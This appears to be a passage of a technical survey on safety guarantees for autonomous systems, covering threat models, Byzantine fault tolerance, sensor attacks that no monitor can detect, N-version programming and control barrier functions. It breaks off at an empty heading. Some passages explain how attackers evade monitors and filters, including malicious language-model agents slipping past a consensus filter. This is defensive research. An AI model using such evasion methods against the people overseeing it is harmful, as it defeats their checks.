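# Guarantees for autonomous systems facing unknown failures and attacks

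## What a guarantee says and what it leaves unknown

An autonomous system is a machine or program that takes in information about its surroundings, chooses an action and carries it out without a person approving each step. Examples include robotaxis, delivery drones and software agents that operate a computer on someone's behalf. Their makers have to deploy them before anyone knows every way they can fail or be attacked. The makers can still offer a guarantee, which is a statement about the system's behaviour that follows from an analysis, provided that stated assumptions hold. An assumption is a condition on the system, its model or its surroundings that must be met for the guarantee to apply.

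### A loop, and a robot that must not enter the road

*Analysis and Design of Uncertain Cyber-Physical Systems* (Pinto, 2023) describes the basic arrangement as a loop. Sensors measure physical quantities, software uses the measurements to estimate the current state, and a control rule picks an action. Actuators such as motors and brakes carry out the action, which changes what the sensors measure next. In an ordinary control system, such as a thermostat, the designers have a good model of what they are controlling and can put limits on its environment. Both are harder to achieve for an autonomous system such as a self-driving car. Its software must infer from camera pixels that the pedestrian light is red, usually using a model learned from data, and nobody can describe in advance every street the car will encounter.

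As a simple example, a delivery robot drives along a straight pavement towards a road that begins 10 m from its starting point. The robot must not enter the road, so its safe set, meaning the states that count as safe, is every position less than 10 m from the start.

On 26 October 2026, a Starship Technologies delivery robot drove onto a pedestrian crossing in Tallinn, Estonia, against a red light. A bus driver braked sharply, the bus hit the robot and standing passengers fell. *Delivery Robot Causes Car Accident With Nine Injuries* (Wilkins, 2026) reported that nine people were injured. According to The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*, the company said the robot misread the signal because of night-time lighting, an illuminated advertisement and the way the pedestrian and vehicle signals lined up.

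### Faults, failures and attacks

A fault is a defect or malfunction in one part of a system, such as a corroded brake cable or a wrong line of code. A failure is the system as a whole not doing what it should, which here means a robot in the road. Many faults never cause a failure. A cable can be corroded for months before the robot needs to brake hard, and even then a second brake may stop it. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004), places an error between the fault and the failure. An error is a wrong internal state that may or may not show on the outside, such as the software having the robot at 6 m when it is at 9 m. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) instead follows an international software standard in which the error comes first and the fault is its manifestation in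 the software, so anyone comparing safety documents from two industries has to check how each uses the terms.

Avižienis and colleagues consider a system to have failed when it doesn't do what it is for, even if it meets its specification, the precise statement of what it must and must not do. For example, a robot that halts at 9.9 m obeys the specification "stay below 10 m". If it blocks a kerb ramp and a wheelchair user has to go round it through traffic, it has still failed, because of a fault in the specification.

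The Tallinn accident does not fit this scheme well. According to Starship, no part broke; the software misread the scene. In *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties*, Gansch and Adee (2023) treat such performance limitations as a separate threat because nobody can write a complete specification for a complex autonomous system, and without one it is hard to tell which part deviated.

An attack is a deliberate attempt to cause failure by someone who can choose the system's inputs or corrupt its parts. It can look exactly like an accident, since mud and black tape both cover a lens, but an attacker chooses which lens to cover and when, rather than leaving it to chance. In *Programming Satan's Computer*, Anderson and Needham called the ordinary accident-prone machine Murphy's and compared designing against a hostile opponent to programming a machine whose answers are "subtly and maliciously wrong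 at the most inconvenient possible moment".

No design can withstand an attacker who can do anything, because that attacker could pick the robot up and throw it into the road. Security analysis therefore starts from a threat model, which states what an attacker is assumed to be able to do. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, sorts attackers on machine-learning systems by their goals, capabilities and knowledge. A threat model for the robot might be that the attacker knows all of its software and can shift its position readings by up to 0.2 m, but cannot touch the brakes. It is important that the threat model is realistic. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US workshop, notes that many defences of image recognition assume small, mathematically bounded changes to an image, whereas in practice changes come from rain, fog or somebody altering the scene.

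### From the model to the street

Engineers can prove things about equations and programs. Nobody can prove anything about a particular wet pavement. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, built their account of guarantees around this gap. An abstract guarantee holds of a model, an operational guarantee holds of the deployed system, and an assumption carries the one over to the other:

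$$(m, x \models \hat{G}) \;\wedge\; (u \models A) \;\Rightarrow\; (w, e \models G)$$

Here *m* is the model and *x* is the data that engineers used at design time, such as training examples or calibration records. The real system is *w*, and *e* is the environment in which it operates. Together they form the configuration *u* = (*w*, *e*, *m*, *x*). Ĝ is the abstract guarantee, *G* the operational one, and *A* the assumption. ⊨ means "satisfies", ∧ means "and", and ⇒ means "implies". So if the model and its data satisfy Ĝ, and the whole configuration satisfies *A*, then the real system in its real environment satisfies *G*.

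For the robot, let *m* be a point moving along a line, and *x* the brake tests and sensor calibrations behind the numbers below. The control program has a single rule: once the position reading reaches 7.5 m, brake to a standstill and stay there. The analysis needs these assumptions:

- the robot starts at rest, with a reading below 7.5 m;
- its true position never exceeds the reading by more than 0.3 m;
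- its speed never exceeds 2 m/s;
- at most 0.5 s pass between the last reading below 7.5 m and full braking;
- full braking slows it by at least 2 m/s every second;
- the road does not begin before 10 m.

At the last reading below 7.5 m the robot is short of 7.8 m. It covers at most 1 m before the brakes bite, and at most 2²/(2 × 2) = 1 m while they act. Altogether

$$7.5 + 0.3 + 2 \times 0.5 + \frac{2^2}{2 \times 2} = 9.8 < 10.$$

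That is Ĝ, and we can establish it by arithmetic. *G* is whether this robot on this pavement stays out of the road. To establish *G* from Ĝ, someone has to take measurements to find out whether the six assumptions are true.

When an assumption fails, the guaranteed result may still occur, but the analysis gives no reason to expect it. If wet leaves halve the braking, for example, the robot may still stop in time by luck or because it was going slowly. One can also cheat by assuming that "the real robot behaves as the model does", which makes the formula true but leaves the entire difficulty in showing that *A* holds. Li and colleagues require that an assumption be both satisfiable and falsifiable, and they rejected statements such as "the environment behaves reasonably" because no observation could count against them. "No distribution shift" means that the data the system meets in use must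 follow the same distribution as the data used to train and calibrate it. This assumption passes their test, since statistical tests can show that the distributions differ.

Li and colleagues reviewed 104 papers from 2014 to 2024 on computer-controlled physical systems: 43 on verification, 36 on control and 25 on runtime assurance, which checks and corrects a system while it runs. They extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees and labelled them by hand. Modelling accounted for 53.8 percent of the assumption labels, and sensing and perception together for 8.5 percent. Perception assumptions made up a smaller share under safety guarantees than under guarantees of performance or feasibility. This is surprising, because failing to detect an obstacle is a common way for a robot to hurt someone. Li and colleagues attribute it to many analyses assuming accurate sensing without saying so. Of the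 assumptions listed for the robot, the 0.3 m bound would be the one most likely to be left unstated.

Explicit assumptions about neural networks were even rarer. Most of them concerned properties fixed in training, such as a limit on how sharply the output can change with the input. Most papers treated the network as just another smooth function inside the model, so when such a guarantee fails, nobody can tell whether the network was responsible. Many safety guarantees, like the robot's, also hold only from particular starting states.

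These figures are direct evidence of how researchers write, but only indirect evidence about deployed machines. Some papers may have left out an assumption because of a page limit, and Li and colleagues concede that they may have counted some assumptions about sensing under their broad label for modelling. Security made up 1 percent of their guarantee labels, but they excluded security papers for practical reasons, so that figure is weak evidence about the security field.

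### Degrees of ignorance

Assumptions differ in how much they leave unknown. Assuming a known failure rate leaves the least unknown. Nobody can tell whether the brake will engage next time, but records of thousands of similar brakes show how often they fail. Pinto writes this as F(t) = P(T ≤ t), the probability that a component's time to failure T is no longer than t, and engineers combine such figures into the probability of an accident. They can't do this for programming mistakes because, as Pinto notes, they have no comparable statistics, so they rely on careful development to keep mistakes out.

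Sometimes a quantity has one fixed value that nobody knows exactly. *Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2023) gives the example of a car whose mass is between 950 and 1,050 kg. More knowledge narrows the range, and weighing the car on a weighbridge would reduce it to almost nothing. The failure rate of a brake can itself be unknown in this way, for example between one in 50,000 and one in 200,000.

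Arbitrary behaviour within a stated set is harder to deal with. The quantity may take any value in the set and change at every moment, in whatever order does the most harm. The robot's position error is an example. A single comparison with a painted mark would correct a constant error, but no calibration can remove one that may change with each reading. Zhu, Li and colleagues, in *Know the Unknowns*, use a bound of this type for programs that sometimes finish late. For example, at most two of any ten consecutive runs may miss their deadline, but they can be any two. An analysis that tolerates every pattern within the bound holds whether the cause is radio interference, a faulty component or somebody jamming the network.

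There are also events that nobody has listed. Gansch and Adee illustrate them with a universe of two planets, whose astronomers have both an exact theory of the orbits and good statistics of past positions. One day a third planet disturbs the other two. Measuring the two known planets more precisely would not have helped, because neither the theory nor the statistics included a third. For the robot, such an event might be a child picking it up at 3 m and putting it down at 9 m. Even a long list may leave events out. Avižienis and colleagues sorted faults by eight two-way distinctions, which gives 256 combinations. They judged 31 of these likely and added that more might be found.

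Gansch and Adee hold that some of this last kind of ignorance always remains when a system operates in an open environment. They advise narrowing the operating domain (the conditions in which a system is designed and approved to work) and continuing to monitor the system in the field. Starship did something similar in Tallinn when it routed its robots away from the junction during its investigation.

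### Why an attacker need not have a rate

The rate at which worn brakes fail, like the rate of earthquakes, does not depend on what safety analysts think, but attackers can read the analysis and respond to it. In *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, Brown and Cox (2011) criticised computing terrorism risk as the probability of an attack, times the probability that it succeeds, times the damage. Suppose that defenders rank five possible attacks by likelihood. An attacker who knows the ranking skips the top two as too well guarded and the bottom two as hopeless, and carries out the third, so the ranking is wrong because the attacker knew it.

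The analysis can still mislead the defender even if it is kept secret. In another of their examples, both sides agree that plan A would succeed with probability 0.3 and plan B with probability 0.6, and the attacker takes whichever looks better. An attacker who can learn nothing more always chooses B. One who can find out beforehand whether B would work chooses B with probability 0.6 and otherwise falls back on A. One who can investigate both plans, and prefers A when both would work, chooses A with probability 0.3, B with probability 0.42, and otherwise does not attack. The defender has the same knowledge in all three cases. If the attacker can investigate B, guarding B alone, as the naive calculation suggests, saves an expected 540,000 lives, while spreading the same budget over both targets saves 576,000. Brown and Cox recommend keeping the whole set of probabilities that fit the defender's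 knowledge and choosing the defence with the smallest worst-case expected loss over that set.

Some attacks, such as petty vandalism by many unconnected people, may occur about as regularly as punctures. But past records would not reveal a rate for attacks by someone who buys the same model of robot, tests stickers on it in a garage and attacks only once a sticker works.

### Three forms of guarantee

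The calculation that ended at 9.8 m gives a worst-case guarantee, which holds for every event in a stated set, however unlikely. The robot stays out of the road for every start, speed, delay and braking strength within the bounds, and for every sequence of position errors up to 0.3 m. The guarantee does not depend on probabilities, so it holds whether the errors are random or chosen by an attacker. It does not cover an attacker who can raise the error to 1 m, in which case the robot may roll on to 10.5 m.

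If the brake fails to engage once in 100,000 demands, independently of everything else, the worst-case guarantee no longer holds for the real robot. But for every start, speed and sequence of errors within the bounds, the robot still stays out of the road with probability at least 0.99999 on each approach. In a fleet that makes 1,000 approaches a day, a robot would then enter the road at most about once every 100 days on average. This guarantee depends on the brake failing independently, because brakes that tend to fail in the cold may fail just when the sensors do.

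Often nobody knows the rate or trusts the bounds, and engineers have only data. The robot's overrun is the distance from the last reading below the braking threshold to the point where it stops. The assumptions above allow an overrun of up to 2.3 m. Suppose engineers instead measure 3,000 stops, find a longest overrun of 1.6 m, and move the threshold from 7.5 m to 8.3 m. They can then state with 95 percent confidence that at least 99.9 percent of future approaches will end short of the road, because the probability that 3,000 independent stops all miss the longest 0.1 percent of overruns is just under 5 percent. This holds only if future stops arise in the same way as the measured ones, so measurements made in summer do not cover winter.

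Two probabilities sit inside that statement, and Li and colleagues recommend writing out both:

$$\Pr_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\Pr_{\Omega}[\text{guarantee}] \ge 1-\alpha\Big] \ge 1-\delta$$

The outer probability is over 𝒟, the collection of the data, and the inner one is over Ω, the runs that follow. For the robot, α is 0.001 and δ is 0.05. If the engineers repeated the whole data collection many times, on average at least 95 in 100 repetitions would produce a threshold this good, but they cannot tell whether theirs was one of them.

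*Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) warns that the inner probability can be undesirable where safety is critical, because it covers most cases but not all. The guarantee also doesn't specify which cases are the exceptions. If icy mornings make up the excepted thousandth, the robot could enter the road on every one of them and the guarantee would still be true. Engineers accept such guarantees largely because stronger ones are hard to get. The participants reported in *Science of Safe AI* that formal verification runs into serious trouble with large systems.

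With an attacker about, the order of "for every" and "with probability" matters as much as the numbers. Suppose that the robot fixes its position by one of 1,000 landmarks, which its software draws at random at start-up, and that a vandal can cover one landmark. If the vandal covers the one in use, the robot ends up in the road. Write *x* for the covered landmark and *r* for the drawn one. Then

$$\text{for every } x:\ \Pr_r[\text{safe}] = 0.999, \qquad\text{but}\qquad \Pr_r[\text{safe for every } x] = 0.$$

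The robot is safe 999 times in 1,000 against a vandal who chooses which landmark to cover before the software draws one. But whichever landmark the software draws, covering one particular landmark defeats the robot, and a vandal who watches where the camera points will cover that one.

Computer scientists have studied the same gap in algorithms that keep a small random summary of a large stream of data. *Tight Bounds on the Cost of Adaptivity for the Meyerson Sketch* (2026) points out that a deterministic algorithm that is correct on every fixed input stays correct when someone chooses the inputs after seeing its earlier outputs. A randomised algorithm may fail in that setting, even if it uses fresh randomness at each step. The Meyerson sketch flips a new coin for every decision, but an opponent who sees its state after each one may still steer it into configurations that inputs chosen in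 advance would almost never produce.

*No Escape from the Quadratic Barrier* (2026) describes one simple defence, which is to keep many independent copies of the random summary and answer each query from a fresh one. This uses up a copy per query. Methods that limit what each answer reveals raise the number of safe queries to roughly the square of the number of copies, and for many such summaries that is about the limit. The guarantee therefore covers only a limited number of queries, which a patient opponent can use up.

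## Guarantees when a limited number of components may behave arbitrarily

The delivery robot stays out of the road only if its true position never exceeds its position reading by more than 0.3 m. An attacker who takes over the position sensor can break that assumption. Engineers can instead fit several sensors and computers and assume that at most *f* of them are faulty or under an attacker's control. Those parts may have Byzantine faults, which means they can behave in any way, including sending conflicting information to different parts of the system. The resulting guarantee covers even unforeseen attacks because the proof doesn't depend on how those parts behave, but it no longer applies once the attacker controls more than *f* parts.

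### Why three computers cannot tolerate one fault

Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, described generals camped around a city who must agree by messenger whether to attack, although some of them may be traitors. The same problem arises inside a vehicle. Suppose that one computer interprets the camera images and sends "stop" or "go" to two brake controllers, one for the left wheels and one for the right. If only one side brakes, the vehicle spins. The design therefore has two requirements:

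- all sound controllers act on the same order;
- if the camera computer is sound, they act on the order it sent.

The controllers may also report to each other what they received. Lamport and colleagues showed that, without signatures, a system needs at least 3*f* + 1 parts to meet both requirements when *f* of them are faulty, so a system of three parts cannot tolerate even one fault.

To see why, suppose that the left controller receives "stop" from the camera computer, while the right controller reports having received "go". There are two possible explanations:

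- The camera computer is sound and sent "stop" to both. The right controller is faulty and its report is false. The left controller must stop, because it has to follow a sound camera computer.
- The camera computer is faulty and sent "stop" to the left and "go" to the right. The right controller is sound and its report is true.

The left controller receives the same messages either way, so it has to stop in both cases. By the same reasoning, the right controller has to obey a "go" order whatever the left one reports. If the camera computer is faulty, the left wheels brake and the right wheels don't, even though both controllers work correctly. Lamport and colleagues advised readers to distrust informal arguments like this one because they had seen equally plausible "proofs" of false results, and they referred readers to a rigorous proof.

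The general bound follows from the fact that three computers cannot tolerate one fault. Suppose a method let six computers tolerate two faults. Three computers could then run it by each simulating two of the six. One faulty computer would corrupt at most two simulated ones, which the method tolerates, so three computers could tolerate one fault, a contradiction. Requiring only approximate agreement doesn't lower the bound. Even if generals need only attack within ten minutes of one another, more than two-thirds of them must be loyal.

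Adding a third brake controller solves the problem for one fault. Each controller sends the order it received to the other two, then takes the majority of the three values it holds. If the camera computer is working, every working controller holds at least two copies of the true order. If the camera computer is faulty, all three controllers are working, so they hold the same three values and reach the same result. This takes nine messages. With two faults among seven computers, the relayed orders must themselves be relayed, and the total rises to 156 messages.

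If nobody can forge signatures, the working parts can reach agreement no matter how many other parts are faulty. The right controller cannot fake an order from the camera computer, and a controller that receives both a signed "stop" and a signed "go" can detect that the camera computer is faulty. This guarantee fails if an attacker steals the signing keys.

Without signatures, the method works only if every message arrives unaltered, every receiver knows who sent it, and receivers can detect missing messages. The guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who alters messages on the wire or impersonates other components. It also doesn't cover a camera computer that misreads a red light and sends "go" to every controller, because the controllers would then all agree on the wrong order.

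The number of faults a system can tolerate also depends on what its components can do. *Byzantine Resilience of Robot Gathering under Round-Robin Scheduling* (2026) shows that robots without memory, moving one at a time in a fixed order, can all meet at one point despite up to ⌊√*n*/2⌋ Byzantine robots among *n*, which is five in a group of 100. The earlier guarantee covered only one Byzantine robot, and nobody knows whether such robots can tolerate a constant fraction of Byzantine robots.

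All these theorems assume that the sound parts follow the procedure correctly, which language models may not do when they try to agree by exchanging proposals. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, ran 600 simulations in which agents built on two small models had to settle on a number, with no malicious agent present. Only 41.6 percent ended in valid agreement. Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, tested 15 honest agents, also built on a small model. The honest agents agreed in seven of ten runs with no malicious agents and in one of ten with two, although a group of 17 can in theory tolerate five.

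Anand and Pappas then had an ordinary program discard the two highest and two lowest proposals before each honest agent made its next one, and all ten runs ended in agreement. However, they had instructed the malicious agents to push towards the extremes, which the filter removes, and had not told them about the filter. They note that an opponent could evade it by proposing values inside the honest range. Larger models may agree more often, but their success rate against one strategy does not guarantee that they will withstand every other strategy.

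### Recovering a position from corrupted sensors

Sensors that all report to one trusted computer cannot send conflicting readings to different recipients, so they need less redundancy. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, worked out how much. Their model is

$$x(t+1) = A\,x(t), \qquad y(t) = C\,x(t) + e(t).$$

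The state *x* might hold the robot's position and speed. The matrix *A* gives the next state from the present one, and *C* gives the readings *y* that exact sensors would produce. The attack *e* is zero for uncorrupted sensors and can take any value at any moment for up to *q* corrupted ones. The set of corrupted sensors is unknown but does not change. Assuming a fixed set is reasonable if taking over a sensor takes much longer than estimating the state.

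The state can be recovered from *T* successive sets of readings exactly when

$$\left|\operatorname{supp}(Cz)\cup\operatorname{supp}(CAz)\cup\dots\cup\operatorname{supp}(CA^{T-1}z)\right| > 2q \quad\text{for every } z \neq 0.$$

Here *z* is the difference between two possible states, and supp lists the sensors whose readings would differ between them. So any two states must produce different readings on more than 2*q* sensors. Equivalently, the readings must still determine the state after any 2*q* sensors are removed. This property is known as sparse observability (Ballotta, Joseph and colleagues, *Sparsity in control problems*, 2026). The factor of two arises because the attacker can corrupt different sensors in each state. If only 2*q* sensors distinguish two states, corrupting one half of them in the first state and the other half in the second can produce identical readings.

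Suppose three exact position sensors read 4, 4 and 9 m, and at most one is corrupted. The robot must be at 4 m, because two sensors would be wrong if it were at 9 m, and all three would be wrong if it were anywhere else. The condition holds for *q* = 1 because any one sensor still determines the position after the other two are removed.

Now suppose there are only two sensors, reading 4 and 9 m. The robot may be at 4 m with the second sensor corrupted, or at 9 m with the first corrupted. The computer receives the same two numbers in both cases, so no algorithm can tell which reading is false. The robot can still stay safe by braking whenever either reading reaches 7.5 m, but the attacker can then halt it at any time by making one sensor read 9 m.

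The number of corrupted sensors a system can tolerate depends on what its sensors measure as well as how many it has. Fawzi and colleagues proved that this number is always less than half the number of sensors, and that it equals the largest whole number below half for "almost all" choices of *A* and *C*. Practical designs can easily be exceptions. If the robot has two position sensors and one speed sensor, it cannot tolerate one corrupted sensor, even though the other two would be sound, because removing both position sensors leaves its position unknown.

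Checking the condition also takes a lot of computation. The straightforward method may have to examine 2<sup>*p*</sup> combinations of *p* sensors, which is over a billion for 30 sensors. A substantially faster general method is unlikely to exist. Finding the smallest set of corrupted sensors that explains the readings is similarly hard. Fawzi and colleagues proposed minimising the total size of the corrections to the readings instead, which is fast but needs a stricter condition to guarantee the right answer.

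### What noise changes

Real sensors are never exact. Suppose an uncorrupted position sensor may be wrong by up to 0.3 m, and the three readings are 4.0, 4.3 and 4.6 m. The robot may be at 4.3 m with all three sensors uncorrupted, or at 4.0 m with the third sensor corrupted. The readings are therefore not enough to recover the exact position or to tell whether an attack is taking place.

The robot can still use the middle reading. If at least two of the three sensors are sound, the middle reading either equals a sound reading or lies between two of them, so it is within 0.3 m of the true position. The stopping calculation requires this bound, which now holds even if an attacker controls one sensor.

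The error can be much larger for quantities that the robot infers. If it calculates its speed from two positions taken 0.1 s apart, each wrong by up to 0.3 m, the result may be wrong by 6 m/s, three times the robot's top speed. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026) credits Pajic and colleagues with extending the recovery guarantee to noise and modelling error. It adds that a safety monitor reading corrupted sensors can lose its guarantee abruptly even where the estimate worsens gradually. According to Ballotta and colleagues, researchers still lack a full analysis of noise for estimators that update with every new measurement, and the extension to nonlinear systems remains open. The lack of a nonlinear extension is a serious gap for vehicles, because turning makes their motion nonlinear.

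### Attacks that no monitor can detect

An attacker who holds enough sensors can avoid raising any suspicion. Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2012), in *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems*, called an attack undetectable if the readings it produces could also have arisen in normal operation:

$$y(x_1, u, t) = y(x_2, 0, t) \quad\text{at all times } t.$$

On the left, the system starts in state *x*₁ under attack *u*. On the right, it starts in *x*₂ with no attack. Suppose the robot starts 2 m along the pavement and an attacker subtracts 2 m from every position reading. An unattacked robot that started at 0 m and drove in the same way would produce the same readings, including speed readings, for the whole journey. The attacked robot begins braking at a true position of 9.5 m, so if it is travelling at full speed, it rolls into the road.

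This argument also applies to accidental errors. An installer who enters a starting point that is off by 2 m causes the same failure, and *Cyber-Physical Attacks in Power Networks* (2011) treats genuine failures as a special case of attacks.

Monitors that use the laws of motion catch more false readings than those that only compare readings taken at the same moment. If a robot has one position sensor and its reading jumps from 4 to 9 m in 0.1 s, the robot would have had to travel at 50 m/s, so the monitor can flag the reading as false. To avoid detection, an attacker has to imitate physically possible motion.

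A monitor can also inject a secret test signal, such as a random light touch on the brakes, and check that the readings respond. This exposes an attacker who replays old readings. It doesn't expose the 2 m shift, because the shifted readings still show the slowing correctly. Pasqualetti and colleagues proved that, in linear systems, test signals never make an undetectable attack detectable, even if the attacker doesn't know the signal. Noise doesn't make such attacks detectable either, and it helps the attacker hide because false readings can imitate it.

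Their attacker knows the whole model and the state at every moment, which is more than most real attackers know. A proof against such an attacker is correspondingly strong. In their simulations, though, an attacker stole water from a reservoir and destabilised a small power grid without detection. They also showed that identifying every set of *k* corrupted parts requires the ability to detect every attack on 2*k* parts. So two position sensors can reveal that one of them is false, but finding the false one takes a third. (An attacker who commands the motors as well can change the robot's motion directly, which calls for a separate analysis.)

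### Why parts fail together

Engineers have to justify the number *f* separately, and for random hardware faults they usually assume that components fail independently. If each of three computers fails independently on one trip in 1,000, two or more fail on the same trip about three times in a million. If a power surge also knocks out all three on one trip in 10,000, that rises to about 103 times in a million. The surge causes a common-cause failure, in which one event disables several supposedly separate parts at once. Knight and Leveson cite an aircraft that crashed because one mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system.

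Components that run identical software share a common cause of failure. Three computers that run the same program fail on the same inputs, and an attacker who finds a way into one can use it on all three. A sticker that fools one copy of an image recogniser fools every copy that sees it. All three components are then corrupted at once, so voting among them does not help. A shared password or update server has the same effect, even when the programs differ.

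Some algorithms do not require operators to specify *f* in advance. In *Reputation-Based Byzantine-Resilient Vector Consensus without Prespecified Fault Bounds* (Huang, Liu and Shi, 2026), each computer compares its neighbours' messages with the median message, keeps a running score of the discrepancies, and ignores neighbours that deviate too much. But the proof still assumes that every honest computer has more honest neighbours than corrupted ones.

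### Programs written separately

One remedy is to have separate teams write the same program and take a vote on the results, a method called N-version programming. Reliability calculations for this method assumed that separately written programs fail independently. To test this assumption, Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, had 27 students at two US universities each write a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the work, and each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on one million further random inputs and compared the results with those of a well-tested reference program.

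The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9 percent of inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two inputs. If the programs had failed independently, at least two would have failed together on only about 127 inputs. The difference is 100 standard deviations, so chance cannot explain it.

About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but can give a wrong answer when the computer rounds. More than one programmer overlooked one of the ways three points can lie on a straight line. In the preliminary analysis, every shared fault occurred at both universities, and the program by the most experienced real-time programmer contained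 several. Knight and Leveson concluded that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so that people working separately make mistakes in the same places.

Knight and Leveson cautioned that their result came from one problem, mostly inexperienced programmers, and programs of at most 1,004 lines. Some proponents of N-version programming still attacked the work. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused these critics of making inaccurate statements about it.

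### What diversity still buys

The best argument for diversity is that voting can help even when programs don't fail independently. Knight and Leveson's own counts support this. On average, a single program failed on about 700 inputs in a million. Among three of the 27 programs chosen at random, two or more fail together on about 37 inputs in a million. This is about 34 times worse than independence predicts, but still 19 times better than a single program.

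Diversity also works better for detecting faults than for outvoting them. On the Airbus A310, two different programs controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by too much for too long. Backup procedures then allowed the aircraft to land safely. This arrangement fails only if both programs make nearly the same mistake, but it needs a safe state to fall back on.

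Coding agents have made extra versions cheap. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), by Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, repeated the 1986 experiment with agents from five vendors, which wrote 23 programs in each of three languages. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) compared the joint failures with what independence would predict:

| Programs | Inputs with joint failures expected under independence | Inputs with joint failures observed |
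|---|---|---|
| Students, Pascal (1986) | 127 | 1,255 |
| Agents, Pascal (2026) | 6 | 426 |
| Agents, Python (2026) | 57 | 424 |
| Agents, Rust (2026) | 6 | 424 |

The agents' programs failed less often than the students', but their failures coincided far more often than they would have if they were independent. The nearly equal counts in the three languages suggest that changing the language did little to reduce these shared failures. Changing the model may not help much either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that different models often give the same wrong answer, and that this is more common among more accurate models. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong.

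The 19-fold improvement is an average over random inputs, but an attacker who tests copies of the programs in private needs only one input that makes two of the three fail together. Diversity makes that input harder to find, because a fault in a single program is no longer enough, but nobody can measure how much harder. Even for random inputs, Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot establish that programs fail independently at the very low failure rates required of life-critical software.

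Knight and Leveson pointed out that hardware designers look for causes that could disable several parts together and change the design to remove those causes, rather than relying on chance to make the parts differ. For the delivery robot, this could mean adding a kerb sensor under the chassis, with its own power supply and a direct connection to the brakes. An attacker who shifts every satellite position by 2 m would still have to defeat the kerb sensor.

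## Guarantees when actuators are hijacked or the dynamics change

In 2021, after the Nauka module docked with the International Space Station, a software failure made its thrusters fire. The station lost control of its attitude, the direction it faces, for 45 minutes. Other thrusters on the station pushed back until Nauka ran out of fuel. *Resilience of Linear Systems to Partial Loss of Control Authority* (Bouvier and Ornik, 2022) was motivated by this incident. The fault was in an actuator that fired without a command, so accurate sensors would not have prevented it. An attacker who takes over a motor creates the same problem. Damage creates a related one. For example, a drone with a bent propeller no longer responds to commands as its designers calculated.

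### Reachable sets and sets a system never has to leave

A system's reachable set contains every state it could reach in a given time under the permitted inputs and disturbances. Suppose the delivery robot is at 4 m and drives towards the road at 0.5 m/s, while wind adds or subtracts up to 0.4 m/s. Its speed stays between 0.1 and 0.9 m/s, so after 5 s it is between 4.5 and 8.5 m. The road is at 10 m, so the robot is safe however the wind blows. After 7 s the interval runs from 4.7 to 10.3 m, which includes the edge of the road, so safety is no longer guaranteed.

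For most realistic systems, engineers can only approximate the reachable set, and what they want to prove determines whether they should overestimate or underestimate it. To show that a robot stays out of the road, they need an overestimate that is guaranteed to include every state the robot could reach, while showing that a damaged aircraft can get to an airport requires an underestimate that is guaranteed to include only states the aircraft can reach.

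A guarantee without a time limit needs a set that the system can stay inside for ever. From every state in such a set, some command must keep the system inside, whatever the disturbance does. The robot's safe set does not have this property. At 9.5 m and 2 m/s the robot is still on the pavement, but it needs another 1 m to stop. If full braking slows it by at least 2 m/s every second, the following smaller set does have the property:

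$$x + \frac{v^2}{4} < 10.$$

Here *x* is the position, *v* the speed towards the road and *v*²/4 the longest possible stopping distance. Under full braking, every metre the robot covers shortens the remaining stopping distance by at least a metre, so the sum never grows. (For simplicity, this leaves out sensor error and reaction time.)

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function turns a set of this kind into a limit on each command. Zhang, Li and Clark (2025), in *Safe Control for Nonlinear Systems under Faults and Attacks via Control Barrier Functions*, describe the safe set by a function *h* of the state that is positive inside the set and zero at its edge. If the state changes at the rate *f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*u* under the command *u*, the command must satisfy

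$$\frac{\partial h}{\partial x}\big(f(x)+g(x)u\big) \ge -\alpha(h(x)),$$

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The left side is the rate at which *h* changes. In words, *h* may fall quickly while the system is far from the edge, must fall more slowly as it gets closer, and may not fall at all once it is there. A system that starts inside the set and always obeys this rule never leaves it.

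Suppose the robot's speed is *u* + *w*, where the motor's contribution *u* is at most 1 m/s in either direction and the wind's contribution *w* is at most 0.4 m/s. Take *h* = 10 − *x* and α(*h*) = *h*/2. The wind may push towards the road at any moment, so the rule becomes

$$u \le \frac{10-x}{2} - 0.4.$$

At 6 m the limit is 1.6 m/s, which the motor cannot reach. At 8 m it is 0.6 m/s, and at 9.2 m it is zero. Any software, including an unverified neural network, may choose any command below the limit.

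The difficulty is finding a function *h* for which a permitted command always exists. If the wind could reach 1.5 m/s, the robot would have to reverse at 1.5 m/s at the edge of the road, which its motor can't do. If the motor sets the acceleration instead of the speed, the rate of change of 10 − *x* depends only on the present speed, which no command can change instantly, so *h* has to include the speed, as 10 − *x* − *v*²/4 does. Zhang and colleagues developed a way to check in advance that a suitable command exists, for systems and functions that can be written as polynomials.

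### When an actuator stops obeying

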